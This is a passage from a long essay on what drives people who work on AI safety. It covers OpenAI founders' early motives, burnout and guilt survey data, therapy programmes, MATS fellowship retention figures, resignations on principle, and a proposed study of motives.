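Brockman was therefore thinking about money, honesty and beating Musk within the same few months. The notes don't show which mattered most. Writing a question in a diary doesn't mean he planned to act on it, and both sides in the case chose extracts to help them win. But the notes are better evidence that he had several motives at once than a public statement would be.

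Musk's remarks were also mixed. On a call in September 2017, he said that OpenAI should become "essentially philanthropic" but with the structure of a company, and that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". By OpenAI's account, he wanted full control and a majority of the shares, partly because he hoped to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. When the founders discussed who would succeed him, he surprised them by talking about his children controlling human-level AI. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk and competing with his AI company when it published this account, so its paraphrases deserve less trust than the notes taken at the time.

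The notes also give some idea of how the founders would have felt if someone else had built the technology. In November 2017 Brockman ranked their options as a for-profit company with suitable controls, a well-funded nonprofit, and leaving to work on their own. All three would have kept him and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever building AI themselves. But they also feared that Musk would have too much control if OpenAI became part of Tesla, his car company, so concern about the outcome could also explain the ranking. Altman seemed more relaxed, and suggested telling Musk it was fine to do similar work at Tesla.

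OpenAI says the for-profit structure let it pursue its mission, and that its nonprofit now holds shares worth about $130 billion. The shares answer the complaint that the charity ended up with nothing, but they don't settle whether a few founders should have had so much influence. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the law professor Dorothy Lund remarked that companies run by people like Musk and Altman, rather than a government-led project, are developing this hugely important technology.

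### When a sense of mission may be accurate

If the danger is real, some people probably have an unusual role in how history turns out. Feeling too ordinary to matter is no better evidence about one's role than feeling chosen. A researcher who in 2005 dismissed the idea of having such a role because it sounded arrogant would have missed a problem that hardly anyone was working on. In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky uses his AI work and his Harry Potter novel as case studies relevant to modesty.

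But a person's work can be very important without deciding the outcome. Suppose the field's 1,100 people together reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that saves 80 million lives on average, or about 73,000 for each person in the field, and few careers could do more good. Yet each person lowers the chance of extinction by less than 1 in 100,000 on average, so almost any one of them could retire tomorrow without changing what happens. A researcher who understands both figures has very little reason to think that the future depends on her, even though she has a strong reason to do the work.

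The head of a leading AI company can more reasonably believe than a junior researcher that his choices matter a great deal, since he can speed up or delay a release. His mistakes matter just as much, so if his sense of mission is accurate, he also has more reason to let other people see his evidence and overrule him.

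## Guilt, fear and burnout

Researchers who think the future depends on them may find it hard to take a weekend off. Those with a more modest view of their role may also feel guilty about resting while people are in danger, or be too frightened to rest. Guilt and fear can motivate people to do a lot of work. Many people in the field suspect that these feelings also wear workers out, though most of the evidence is self-reported.

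### A survey from 2026

In 2026, a team led by Spencer Greenberg, founder of ClearerThinking.org, surveyed people working on existential risk, factory farming and related causes. It asked whether the work caused psychological difficulties, how serious these were and what had helped. Greenberg described the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to build careers around such problems. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, since some questions were optional and some people did not finish. Rodriguez (2026), the interviewer, gives an overall figure of about 80. Respondents were mostly between 25 and 45 and had usually worked in their field for less than ten years.

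Respondents chose their difficulties from a list, and the median respondent chose six. The most common was trouble switching off from work (68 per cent), followed by imposter syndrome (60), burnout (59), guilt (56) and anxiety or worry (54). Some 52 per cent said their difficulties did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression.

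Some respondents who chose burnout may not have meant a lasting condition. Greenberg says the word can cover anything from losing motivation to feeling too stressed to function, so someone might have chosen it because of one bad month.

With 80 respondents, chance alone could move the burnout figure by about 11 percentage points either way. Who decided to answer probably matters more. If only 30 per cent of people in these fields had ever experienced burnout, but they were 3.4 times as likely as everyone else to fill in a survey about psychological difficulties, burnout would appear in 59 per cent of the responses. But this survey, like earlier ones of the field, probably missed people who had already left, which would make the figure too low.

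The published figures don't separate AI risk workers from people who campaign against factory farming. *Knowing too much alone*, an essay about distress among people in AI safety and governance, argues mostly by analogy, and its author knew of no study of that group.

Greenberg's team also recorded guilt as a difficulty of the work, not a motive for it. Someone motivated by curiosity could still feel guilty. Even if guilt and burnout were correlated, either could cause the other, because people who burn out get less done and then have more to feel guilty about.

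### When no amount of work feels like enough

Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe could always do more, unlike an accountant, who can go home when the accounts are finished. One survey respondent wrote that "'I did enough today' almost never arrives."

In 80,000 Hours' *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges*, Boettcher, a therapist, describes struggling with the belief that any capacity left over at the end of the day is a moral error. She finds the logic quite defensible, since people who want to use their resources for a purpose ought to use any they notice going unused. But she objects that following this rule keeps people permanently close to exhaustion. They are then more likely to burn out and need a long break, and they can't enjoy a moment of ease without accusing themselves of something.

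Therapists who treat people working on existential risk told Rodriguez that chronic stress often turns into a cycle of sprints and crashes. These sprints may achieve little overall. Suppose a researcher works 60 hours a week for 26 weeks, then manages only 15 hours a week for the next 13. Over the whole period she averages 45 hours a week, the same as a colleague who works 45 hours every week. If her crash lasts any longer, or if she makes more mistakes in the last ten hours of a 60-hour week, she will get less done than he does.

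Guilt about resting may also involve other motives. Rodriguez had told herself that she wanted to work harder purely for impact, but on reflection she thought she partly wanted people to admire her for it and her manager to see her as a good student. She also told 80,000 Hours that her guilt was connected to a feeling of being special, which she called a bit of a saviour complex. Realistically, she thought, a few extra hours in one week were not going to save the world. Greenberg added that people in a community that admires hard work can end up competing over who can push themselves hardest, even past the point where anyone admires it.

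A sense of duty can also lead people to take work that doesn't suit them. One anonymous person, whose survey response appeared under 80,000 Hours' interview with Boettcher, had been happy working with children before joining an effective altruism reading group and fellowship in 2020. Arguments and rough calculations convinced them that the movement needed them, so they left their career, although they could already see that leaving was bad for them personally. They spent years unproductive and unhappy, and kept going partly because many effective altruists they knew were also suffering and still doing the work. When they tried to go back to their old career, they could no longer do it as well. They would pay about a third of their net worth to undo it all.

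This is one person's account, and they don't say which cause they worked on, but it describes one way guilt can lower the quality of work as well as cut it short. The person treated their unhappiness as something to put up with, when it was also evidence that they were in the wrong job. They suggest that organisers encourage newcomers to try a side project before giving anything up, and take more care with people who are especially anxious or eager to please.

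### Losing hope

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer argues that burnout and depression in AI safety usually come from a lack of hope rather than overwork, because it is miserable to work on something you don't expect to succeed when you think failure will kill you. The writer knows many people who took weeks or months off and came back with the same problem. The essay advises people in this position to first ask whether their work has a reasonable chance of helping, and to stop doing it if it doesn't. It advises those who still think a long shot is worthwhile to choose work they enjoy, so that they get something out of it even if it fails.

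Hopelessness and depression can make each other worse. One suggested check is whether someone feels hopeless about other things too, such as a friendship or a plan to move house. If she does, depression is probably making AI look hopeless. If she has thought for years that the odds of a good outcome were terrible, and was cheerful for most of that time, the odds probably aren't what is bothering her now.

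In Greenberg's survey, only 29 per cent of people reported hopelessness or depression, which were counted together. These feelings are therefore unlikely to explain most of the strain, but they could still account for many of the worst cases. Overall, 45 per cent of people had considered cutting back or leaving. Of every 100 people, that could include 20 of the 29 who reported hopelessness or depression and 25 of the other 71, which would make the first group about twice as likely to have considered it.

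Some respondents said their anxiety had eased once they started working on the problem. A few complained that the survey didn't let them say the work had improved their mental health. Greenberg compares this to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which people go back to activities they used to value, whether or not they expect to enjoy them. He thinks people can feel better by doing something useful without first settling whether humanity is doomed. However, people who felt worse after starting the work may have left before the survey.

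Rodriguez deals with her doubts by dividing possible futures into three groups: those where nothing anyone does will prevent a catastrophe, those where there was never any danger, and those where effort could make a difference. She sets aside the first two and works for the third. This is a sensible way to decide what to do, since her choices only matter in the third group, but it may not comfort someone who thinks that group is very small.

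### The comparison with academics

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Greenberg's results, one commenter suspected that AI risk workers were flattering themselves by blaming their distress on the importance of their work. The commenter thought much of the distress might be the ordinary strain of a competitive job with long hours and uncertain prospects, and used an AI model to find comparable figures for early-career academics.

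The figures came from two international surveys by the journal *Nature*, one of 6,320 PhD students in 2019 and another of 7,600 postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate). They also came from a meta-analysis of nine studies covering 15,626 PhD students, and from smaller studies of 302 PhD students in Australia and 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin.

| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
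|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns (PhD students worldwide) |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts (Australia) |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% had clinically significant symptoms (meta-analysis) |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression (meta-analysis) |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely, during the pandemic (Berlin) |
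| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns (postdocs) |

The two columns mostly measure different things. Choosing "anxiety or worry" from a list is a much lower threshold than having clinically significant symptoms, so the difference between 54 and 17 per cent doesn't show that AI risk workers are more anxious. Greenberg found that few of his respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder. If that is right, they may be healthier than the PhD students in the meta-analysis, though he didn't give a percentage to compare. The commenter also listed a source that put symptoms of anxiety disorders among academics at 39 per cent, so the academic figures vary a lot.

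Another participant replied that academia is notorious for poor mental health, and has low pay, too many PhDs and little job security. The participant argued that AI safety has more money and fewer of these problems, so if its workers are just as distressed, the subject itself must be adding to their distress. This would be convincing if most people in AI safety had secure jobs, but the first commenter pointed out that many move between short fellowships and temporary grants.

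The cause of the distress affects what would help. If insecure work is to blame, longer contracts would do more good than a healthier attitude to guilt. Comparing safety researchers with capabilities researchers at the same company would make the cause easier to identify than comparing them with academics, because safety and capabilities researchers often have similar pay, hours and managers. If only the safety researchers struggled to switch off, fear or moral pressure would be a more likely explanation than working conditions.

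Some strain comes from the material people handle. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) discusses the mental health of red-teamers, who try to make AI systems produce harmful output so that developers can prevent it. They can spend hours looking at violent text and images. The paper describes how organisations could adapt existing safeguards to protect them. Even a red-teamer with healthy motives could have trouble forgetting what she saw.

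### Treating AI risk as an emergency

Fear prepares people for a short burst of drastic action, but Greenberg thinks it works badly as a permanent state. The therapists Rodriguez spoke to said people often feel a kind of high when they first learn about existential risk, because they have discovered something important and can help. Later, some slip into a constant low-level state of emergency, in which they keep checking the news and can't slow down.

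Following the news compulsively can keep the fear going. Greenberg has a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. The friend checks the forecast constantly and cancels if the weather looks doubtful, so he comes away from each good flight believing that flying is safe only if he checks. Someone who reads every new post about AI may likewise come to feel that constant checking keeps her safe. Rodriguez noted that flying really is safe and AI may not be, but thought the comparison still held, because reading every update doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg advises choosing a few good sources, checking them regularly and ignoring the rest.

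In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon, a long-standing member of the rationalist community, argues that what people should give up for AI risk depends on how long the emergency will last and how well they know what to do about it. Skipping a night's sleep can help someone who has five hours to solve a problem, but not someone who has a year. Someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage may be right to take a dull job with very long hours, because she knows exactly what the money will do. When nobody knows what will work, people are better off keeping their health, friends and wider interests, since any of them might turn out to be useful.

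Suppose a researcher overworks for a year and gets an extra 0.3 years' worth of research done, but is left so depleted that she does 0.1 less in every year afterwards. If the crucial period lasts two years, including the year of overwork, she comes out 0.2 ahead. If it lasts four years she breaks even, and if it lasts ten she ends up 0.6 behind. If two years and ten years are equally likely, she loses 0.2 on average. The result could change if early research were much more valuable than later research.

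Salamon advises most people against burning themselves out over AI risk, mainly because she thinks people don't yet know how to make AI safe. She is more confident of this than of the timing, and would not be surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years or more than thirty years from now. She has seen people burn themselves out in machine-learning internships that seemed to have little to do with reducing the risk. Many people have also told her that they lost the ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests because of effective altruism or AI safety. She thinks this harms the research too, because exhausted people are less likely to notice anything new.

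A sense of emergency can also improve someone's life by making her drop pointless obligations and face things she has been avoiding. To tell whether the shock is useful, Salamon suggests looking at what happens to her general abilities. Someone who has had a useful shock might exercise, study and repair her friendships. Someone who is overextending herself might rely on stimulants, live in an unpleasant house and say she has no time to read a textbook.

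Salamon's warning about giving up personal goals comes partly from experience. Around 2016 she badly wanted to try to have a child, but she thought powerful AI might arrive soon and that her work on safety could matter. She examined her feelings carefully and asked people she trusted to check her reasoning, both then and a few years later. Most of them thought she was fine, but she ended up in what she calls "a sort of bleached out depression" and found it hard to care about anything. She can't know how she would have felt if she had chosen differently, but her story suggests that even careful people can misjudge what they can do without.

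One reader loved the essay but thought some people needed the opposite advice, because they might ask too little of themselves and could do harder work without breaking down. The reader also disliked treating AI risk and ordinary life as separate subjects, since a parent who wants her children to grow up has a personal reason to work on the risk. Salamon agreed that both belong to one world. But she worried that someone who plans to have children "after the Singularity", when advanced AI has transformed the world, may say so sincerely while the rest of her mind concludes that she has given up.

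It may also be hard to take away the fear without losing some of the effort. In the forum discussion of Greenberg's survey, one person argued that people change careers and work hard because they believe something terrible could happen, and that the same belief makes them anxious. If so, the most anxious people might also be the hardest workers, even if anxiety itself did nothing to help them.

### Finding other reasons to work

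People who motivate themselves with guilt often fear that they would stop working without it. Greenberg takes this fear seriously and borrows a distinction between "dirty fuel" and "clean fuel" from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. Dirty fuel means getting work done by being harsh on oneself, which often works but does a lot of psychological harm. Clean fuel means motives that don't do this harm, such as enthusiasm, other people's company or interest in the subject.

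In self-determination theory, working to avoid guilt is close to controlled motivation, even when nobody else is pressuring the person. The psychologist Robert Vallerand makes a related distinction between harmonious passion, which people take up freely and can set aside, and obsessive passion, which they feel compelled to pursue, often because their self-esteem depends on it. Two researchers may both love their work and stay late to finish the same experiment, but the one with harmonious passion would find it easier to enjoy the next day off.

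Greenberg doubts that anyone can simply switch from one kind of motivation to the other, so he recommends small experiments on tasks that don't matter much. Rodriguez gave the example of wanting to learn about a subject because people might judge her for not knowing it. Greenberg suggested that she look for any other reason to learn it, such as interest, and then study in a way that suited that reason, perhaps by choosing a project that excited her over the fastest way to cover the material. If she found no other reason, that would also be useful to know.

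In another exercise, David Burns, a psychiatrist who helped to popularise cognitive behavioural therapy, asks people to imagine a dial that controls how strongly they feel an emotion, and to decide where they would set it. Patients sometimes resist therapy because they think the therapist wants to remove their fear altogether, which seems wrong when the danger is real. Rodriguez had been arguing that intense fear was the correct response to the facts. When Greenberg asked her about the dial, she immediately said she would turn it down a long way, though not to zero.

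Boettcher advises people to separate how well their work is going from their worth as people. People trying to do the most good are always asking what is wrong with a project and how to improve it. Those questions are useful for a project, but people easily start asking them about themselves, and then they always feel they fall short. Rodriguez used to dismiss self-compassion as a way of lowering her standards. Boettcher replied that people can keep their standards as high as they like and still be kind to themselves when they miss them. She also said that self-compassion improves performance more than self-criticism does.

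These proposals are plausible, but nobody has compared AI risk workers who tried them with similar people who didn't. Greenberg was also promoting a self-help book on the day the interview came out. His argument that guilt is inefficient is awkward because it makes output the reason to rest. Someone who accepts it might spend a walk in the woods wondering whether she will be more productive afterwards.

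Rodriguez admitted that 80,000 Hours has a similar problem. The organisation urges people to be more ambitious because the problems are so large, and she thinks the resulting expectations are a source of guilt. Feeling less important might make her happier, but she wasn't sure how to recommend that without undermining the organisation's message.

### What therapy programmes have measured

Good evidence supports therapy in general. According to Boettcher, people who get therapy do about 0.8 standard deviations better on average than people who don't. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person who had therapy is better off than 79 per cent of those who had none. The type of therapy matters much less than whether the client trusts the therapist and expects to improve.

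That trust can be hard to build when the client fears an AI catastrophe. A common CBT exercise is to consider the evidence for and against a worrying thought, which often helps someone who thinks a friend has stopped liking her. But Greenberg points out that people who work on existential risk have usually spent a long time on the evidence already and concluded that the danger is real. If a therapist treats the fear as irrational, the client may feel more alone with it.

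Rethink Wellbeing, a charity founded in 2023, runs online group programmes for effective altruists and others who want to do a lot of good. In its main programme, small groups practise CBT techniques with a trained volunteer for about eight weeks. In 2023 it reported that its first 42 participants had gained 5 to 9 productive hours a week and that their mental health had improved. There was no control group, and the charity said it needed a randomised trial to find out whether the programme had caused the improvement.

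Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* reports an average gain of 8 hours a week for the main programme in 2024. Only 2.7 of those hours are extra time spent working. The charity derives the other 5.2 from participants' own judgement that they had become about 19 per cent more productive while they worked. The average covers 48 of the 59 people who started, because 8 dropped out and 3 didn't complete the later survey. If those 11 had gained nothing, the average would be about 6.5 hours.

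Participants might also have improved without any help. People tend to sign up for therapy when things are going badly, and bad periods often end by themselves. Suppose someone who normally manages 30 productive hours a week joins when she is managing only 24. If she is back to normal twelve weeks later, she will report a gain of 6 hours a week even if the programme did nothing.

The charity had hoped to run a randomised trial in 2024. But the registry entry for that year's study, Rethink Wellbeing's *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of a Guided Online Self-Help Program* (2024), describes about 150 people choosing between four versions of the programme, which differed in the type of therapy, the amount of guidance and whether people worked in groups or pairs. More motivated people might therefore have chosen more demanding versions. Everyone also got some kind of programme, so the study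 couldn't show how much people would have improved without one.

In 2026, Rethink Wellbeing's *We gave EAs 6 extra impactful hours per week* claimed similar results for the third year running. Repeating the result makes a fluke less likely, but the same pattern would appear every year if people signed up at a low point and then recovered on their own. The programme takes about 5 hours a week for eight weeks, so a real gain of 6 hours a week would make up for that time in less than seven weeks. Even a much smaller gain could be worthwhile if it lasted. To test whether the programme causes the gain, the charity could assign places by lottery when it has too many applicants and compare those who start now with those who have to wait.

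One reader thought it was odd to sell therapy as a way to get more done when pressure to be productive was making many effective altruists ill. They asked whether the charity would still tell a client with symptoms of burnout to take generous time off. Someone from the charity replied by quoting its programme manager's earlier answer to a similar concern. She had said that talking about productivity attracts clients, and that the sessions give them a chance to stop measuring their worth by how much they get done. Clients don't have to do any particular work afterwards.

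In 2024, Rethink Wellbeing reported that one in five participants felt more committed to effective altruism after the programme, and that nobody felt less committed. The charity presents this as a possible benefit for the movement, though people who lost their commitment may have stopped answering its surveys. A drop in some people's commitment could also be a good result, because a researcher who has kept going only out of guilt might recover and realise she wants to do something else.

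## Who stays and who leaves

In figures on who stays in AI safety, a researcher who is no longer driven by guilt and moves to another field counts as a loss, while one who is miserable but afraid to leave counts as a success. The figures are still useful because researchers need to know how many people stay before they can study why.

### What the 80 per cent counts

The best-known figure comes from MATS, a research training programme that gives its fellows a mentor, a stipend and office space for about 12 weeks. When advertising its summer 2026 programme, MATS said that about 80 per cent of the 446 people who had taken part "now work directly in AI safety/security". This figure covers only what alumni are doing now, although people often repeat it as the share who "remain" in the field. It would include someone who left for two years and came back, and it gives someone who finished a few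 months ago the same weight as someone who finished in 2022.

Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two directors, said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that 80 per cent of alumni had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, and that some of these were independent researchers living on grants. He thought 98 per cent had some kind of work, which leaves about 18 per cent working outside AI safety. They may include both people who lost interest and people who couldn't find a post in the field.

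By September 2026 the share had fallen to 75 per cent and the number of participants had risen to 631, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. If 80 per cent of the first 446 were still working in the field, only about 63 per cent of the 185 newer participants were. If 80 per cent of the newer participants were working in it, the share among the first 446 had dropped to about 73 per cent. The overall fall could mean that newcomers are finding it harder to get started or that older alumni are leaving. MATS also worded the two claims slightly differently, so it may not have counted exactly the same jobs each time.

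Surveys of alumni tend to make a programme look better than it is. In 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered a survey. According to an analysis of the survey, the most engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply, so MATS should treat the results as an upper bound on its impact.

*Where do AI safety fellows go?* tries to avoid this problem by looking people up instead of asking them. It used the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that about 80 per cent were working in AI safety. But the author produced that figure quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement about which jobs counted, and calls it a rough indication.

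The profiles also cover only a third to a half of all alumni, because they include only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. A reader pointed out that the author had found 218 people from MATS, while MATS claimed 446, and suspected that many of the missing people had left the field and no longer thought the fellowship worth listing. If 40 per cent of alumni list the fellowship and 80 per cent of those work in AI safety, but only half of the rest do, the share for all alumni is 62 per cent.

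### From one fellowship to the next

In the forum discussion that compared AI risk workers with academics, one participant argued that staying in the field may often mean moving between temporary positions. Training programme organisers expect to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, while the field has only about 1,100 full-time workers by the 2025 estimate. Many fellowships last only a few months, so one person could hold several in a year. Even so, entry positions seem to far outnumber long-term ones.

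The LinkedIn profiles give some support to this view. Of the 647 people, 21.5 per cent had done at least one other fellowship, and 11.1 per cent had done another afterwards. The share who did another afterwards was 20.2 per cent for ERA, which seems to prepare people for other fellowships, and 6.9 per cent for MATS. These rates will probably rise, because some people were still on their first fellowship when the author checked.

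*Where do AI safety fellows go?* suggests that repeat fellowships are inefficient. A commenter disagreed, comparing them to the several internships students try before graduating, and said that about a tenth of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. Another commenter wondered how many people apply for a second fellowship mainly for money to continue their research, in which case a simple grant might suit them better.

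MATS also lets its fellows apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 75 per cent continue. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that roughly 80 per cent of applicants for the extension are accepted. If both figures describe the same cohorts, more than nine in ten fellows apply. They may apply because they love the research or because they have no better option.

In 2024, an early cohort of 36 people did MATS's four-month extension. About five months later, MATS heard from 18 of them. Eleven were working on AI safety full-time, four were doing some work related to it, and three were unemployed. Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were studying for a PhD, so most of those still in the field did not have an ordinary job in it.

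The unemployment rate of 17 per cent amounts to three people. Half the cohort didn't reply, so the true rate could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if all the non-respondents had work, to 58 per cent, if none of them did. MATS attributed the three cases partly to its own failure to prepare people for what came next.

### Why these figures reveal little about motive

The published figures aren't broken down by people's original motives, so they can't show whether curious people last longer than frightened ones. Applicants to MATS in 2026 did have to write about their motivation, but they were trying to win a place, so their answers may not reflect their real motives.

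The 2024 cohort also shows why a single question about motive may not help. Almost everyone said they wanted the extension because they were excited about continuing their research, so that reason can't explain why eleven of them were working full-time on AI safety five months later and three had no work.

Many people leave the field, or never enter it, because they can't find a job in it. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. Organisations that had money still turned down promising juniors because they could hire only people who needed little supervision. Kidd has written that many of the applicants MATS rejects are very capable and can't find a better option. A researcher in this position could be completely devoted to reducing the risk and still be working in another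 field a year later.

Near the end of the 2024 extension, 16 people described what made them unsure about their careers. Most worried about the small number of jobs and whether they had enough experience to get one. Some mentioned visas or the instability of living on grants. Only a few doubted their motivation for technical work or wondered whether alignment was unsolvable. If those few later left the field, motive may have been part of the reason, but the published results don't link individuals' doubts to their next jobs.

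Management and working conditions matter too. The resident who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation met people who were surprised by how often senior colleagues communicated badly or neglected ordinary tasks. The resident also describes a well-connected newcomer who was fairly sure about making a major life change to work on AI safety, but who burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career. The newcomer already found it hard to separate work from private life, and living in the Bay Area made that harder, so workload didn't seem to be the only cause. Someone equally committed who lived elsewhere might have stayed for years.

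Researchers also can't use people's thoughts about leaving as a substitute for data on departures. In Greenberg's survey, 45 per cent of respondents had considered cutting back or leaving, but none of them had left when they answered.

### Staying in the field with a different goal

Retention figures don't measure value drift. Someone who joined to prevent a catastrophe but now mainly wants her company to win still counts as retained, while someone who leaves may be counted as a loss even though her values haven't changed.

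Imagine that 100 people enter the field with the same goal. Five years later, 80 are still in it, but 15 of them now care mainly about something else. Of the 20 who left, 8 still pursue the original goal, perhaps by giving away part of their salary or by working on AI policy in an ordinary government job. In total, 73 people still pursue the goal, including 8 whom a count of people in the field would miss.

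Jobs at the leading AI companies are especially hard to classify. The LinkedIn study estimated that about 30 of the 647 people, or 4.5 per cent, worked at these companies outside the teams explicitly responsible for safety. A reader had called how many people take such jobs the biggest unanswered question about fellowships, since a programme that trains people for capabilities research could make the danger worse.

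Some of those 30 people may have stopped worrying about AI risk, others may believe they can do more good from inside, and some may have failed to get a safety job. Most people in the 2024 MATS extension wanted to join a leading company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned this and managed it. One member of the cohort did join such a company, in a technical job unrelated to safety, but nobody could tell from the job alone whether that person's values had changed.

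### Leaving at a cost

Resignations can be better evidence of motive than job titles, particularly when leaving means giving up a large sum of money. Fewer people will do that than will say safety matters more to them than money.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares by refusing. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take away shares that former employees had already earned. This weakens the evidence about his motive only slightly, because he thought the money was at stake when he made the decision. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before he had worked there long enough to keep his equity.

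The two sacrifices differ slightly. Kokotajlo risked shares he had already earned, while Coxon gave up shares he could have earned by staying, as most people do when they leave a company that pays partly in equity. How much such a sacrifice reveals about motives depends on the amount and the timing. Leaving a month before a large payment is much stronger evidence than leaving three years before it, when the shares might still become worthless.

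If a researcher gives up $2 million to leave, then leaving was worth at least that much to her. If she stays, it was worth less, but she might still have given up $1 million for her principles. Resigning on principle is also a smaller sacrifice for a researcher with $20 million in the bank than for one with a mortgage and a visa tied to her job.

Resigning can also bring admiration, as it did for Kokotajlo, which may partly make up for the lost money. That doesn't mean he left to be admired, and he couldn't have been sure how people would react. Giving up money rules out money as the main motive for leaving, but not status, anger at a manager or exhaustion.

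Someone who makes a sacrifice is more likely to believe what she says, though she may still be wrong. The sacrifice also shows what she wanted when she left, which may have changed since she joined.

### Signing a letter and staying

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and kept their jobs. Signing a letter is usually a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and how much a signer risks depends on the employer. Someone who signs against her managers' wishes may lose their trust or miss a promotion. If her managers agree with the letter, she may lose nothing and could even please them. Each signer is also safer when many colleagues sign.

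An employee who signs puts her belief on record and lets silent doubters know they are not alone. She can also use her knowledge and position in a way that a former employee can't. But she may be staying because she thinks she can change the company, because she wants to keep the salary and feel better about accepting it, or both.

Her later behaviour could help separate them. If her employer ignores the letter, she might refuse a particular project, raise the matter with the board or leave. If she appears to do nothing, her signature will look less like a commitment, though she may be pressing her case in private.

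Anyone who judged motives only from well-known resignations and letters would learn mostly about people who were willing to speak in public.

### A study that could answer the question

A better study would ask people about their motives as they enter the field, get independent judgements of their work, and keep following those who leave.

Researchers from outside the field should ask about motives after the programmes have made their decisions, and promise never to show the answers to employers or funders. Participants would rate several motives instead of naming one. They could also make a choice with real consequences, such as whether to spend a small grant on repeating someone else's experiment or starting their own. The researchers would repeat the questions every year, since someone who joined out of fear might stay because the work interests them.

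The study should include people who narrowly missed a place. MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers in its summer 2026 round. Its mentors ranked candidates and kept waiting lists, so it already knows who narrowly missed. Following only successful applicants would miss people whose motives kept them working on the problem without any help.

Such a study would also need many more people than one cohort provides. If 80 per cent of curious people and 70 per cent of frightened people were still in the field after five years, researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 60 in each group, the gap would have to be about 24 percentage points for them to have the same chance. Several programmes would have to pool their cohorts, which looks possible with more than 2,000 places a year.

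Researchers should find out whether each person who left had turned down a suitable post or was never offered one. For example, two groups of 100 people might each lose 30. In the frightened group, 25 resign and 5 run out of funding. In the curious group, 5 resign and 25 run out of funding. Retention is 70 per cent in both groups, but fear looks much worse for persistence than curiosity once the reasons for leaving are known.

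Judging quality is harder. Reviewers should see the work without names or employers, and rate separately whether it is correct and whether the question was worth asking. They should also see research plans written at fixed times, so that people who withheld dangerous results or spent a year on a hard problem don't appear to have done nothing. The field is so small that reviewers will recognise some authors anyway, so some reviewers should come from outside it.

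The ratings should continue after a fellowship ends. Some of the people MATS interviewed thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Reviewers could also judge the same work again several years later, when they know more about which questions mattered.

To detect whether a participant's goal has changed, the researchers could ask her every year how pleased she would be if a rival group solved her problem first, or whether she would still support a safety rule that hurt her employer. They could compare her answers with what she did when such a choice arose. They should pay participants to reply, especially those who have left, and ask each one at the start for permission to contact a friend or relative if she stops answering.

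Even this study couldn't prove that motives cause people to stay, because researchers can't assign people to be curious or afraid. Someone with rich parents may find it easier both to follow her curiosity and to get by between grants. The researchers could record savings, skills, visas and family commitments at the start and compare people in similar circumstances, but they would still miss some differences.

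Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that 2033 was a reasonable central estimate for the arrival of human-level AI, with a 20 per cent chance of it by 2028. A five-year study that began in 2027 would finish in 2032, only a year before that central estimate, so it should publish results every year, starting with who has left and why.
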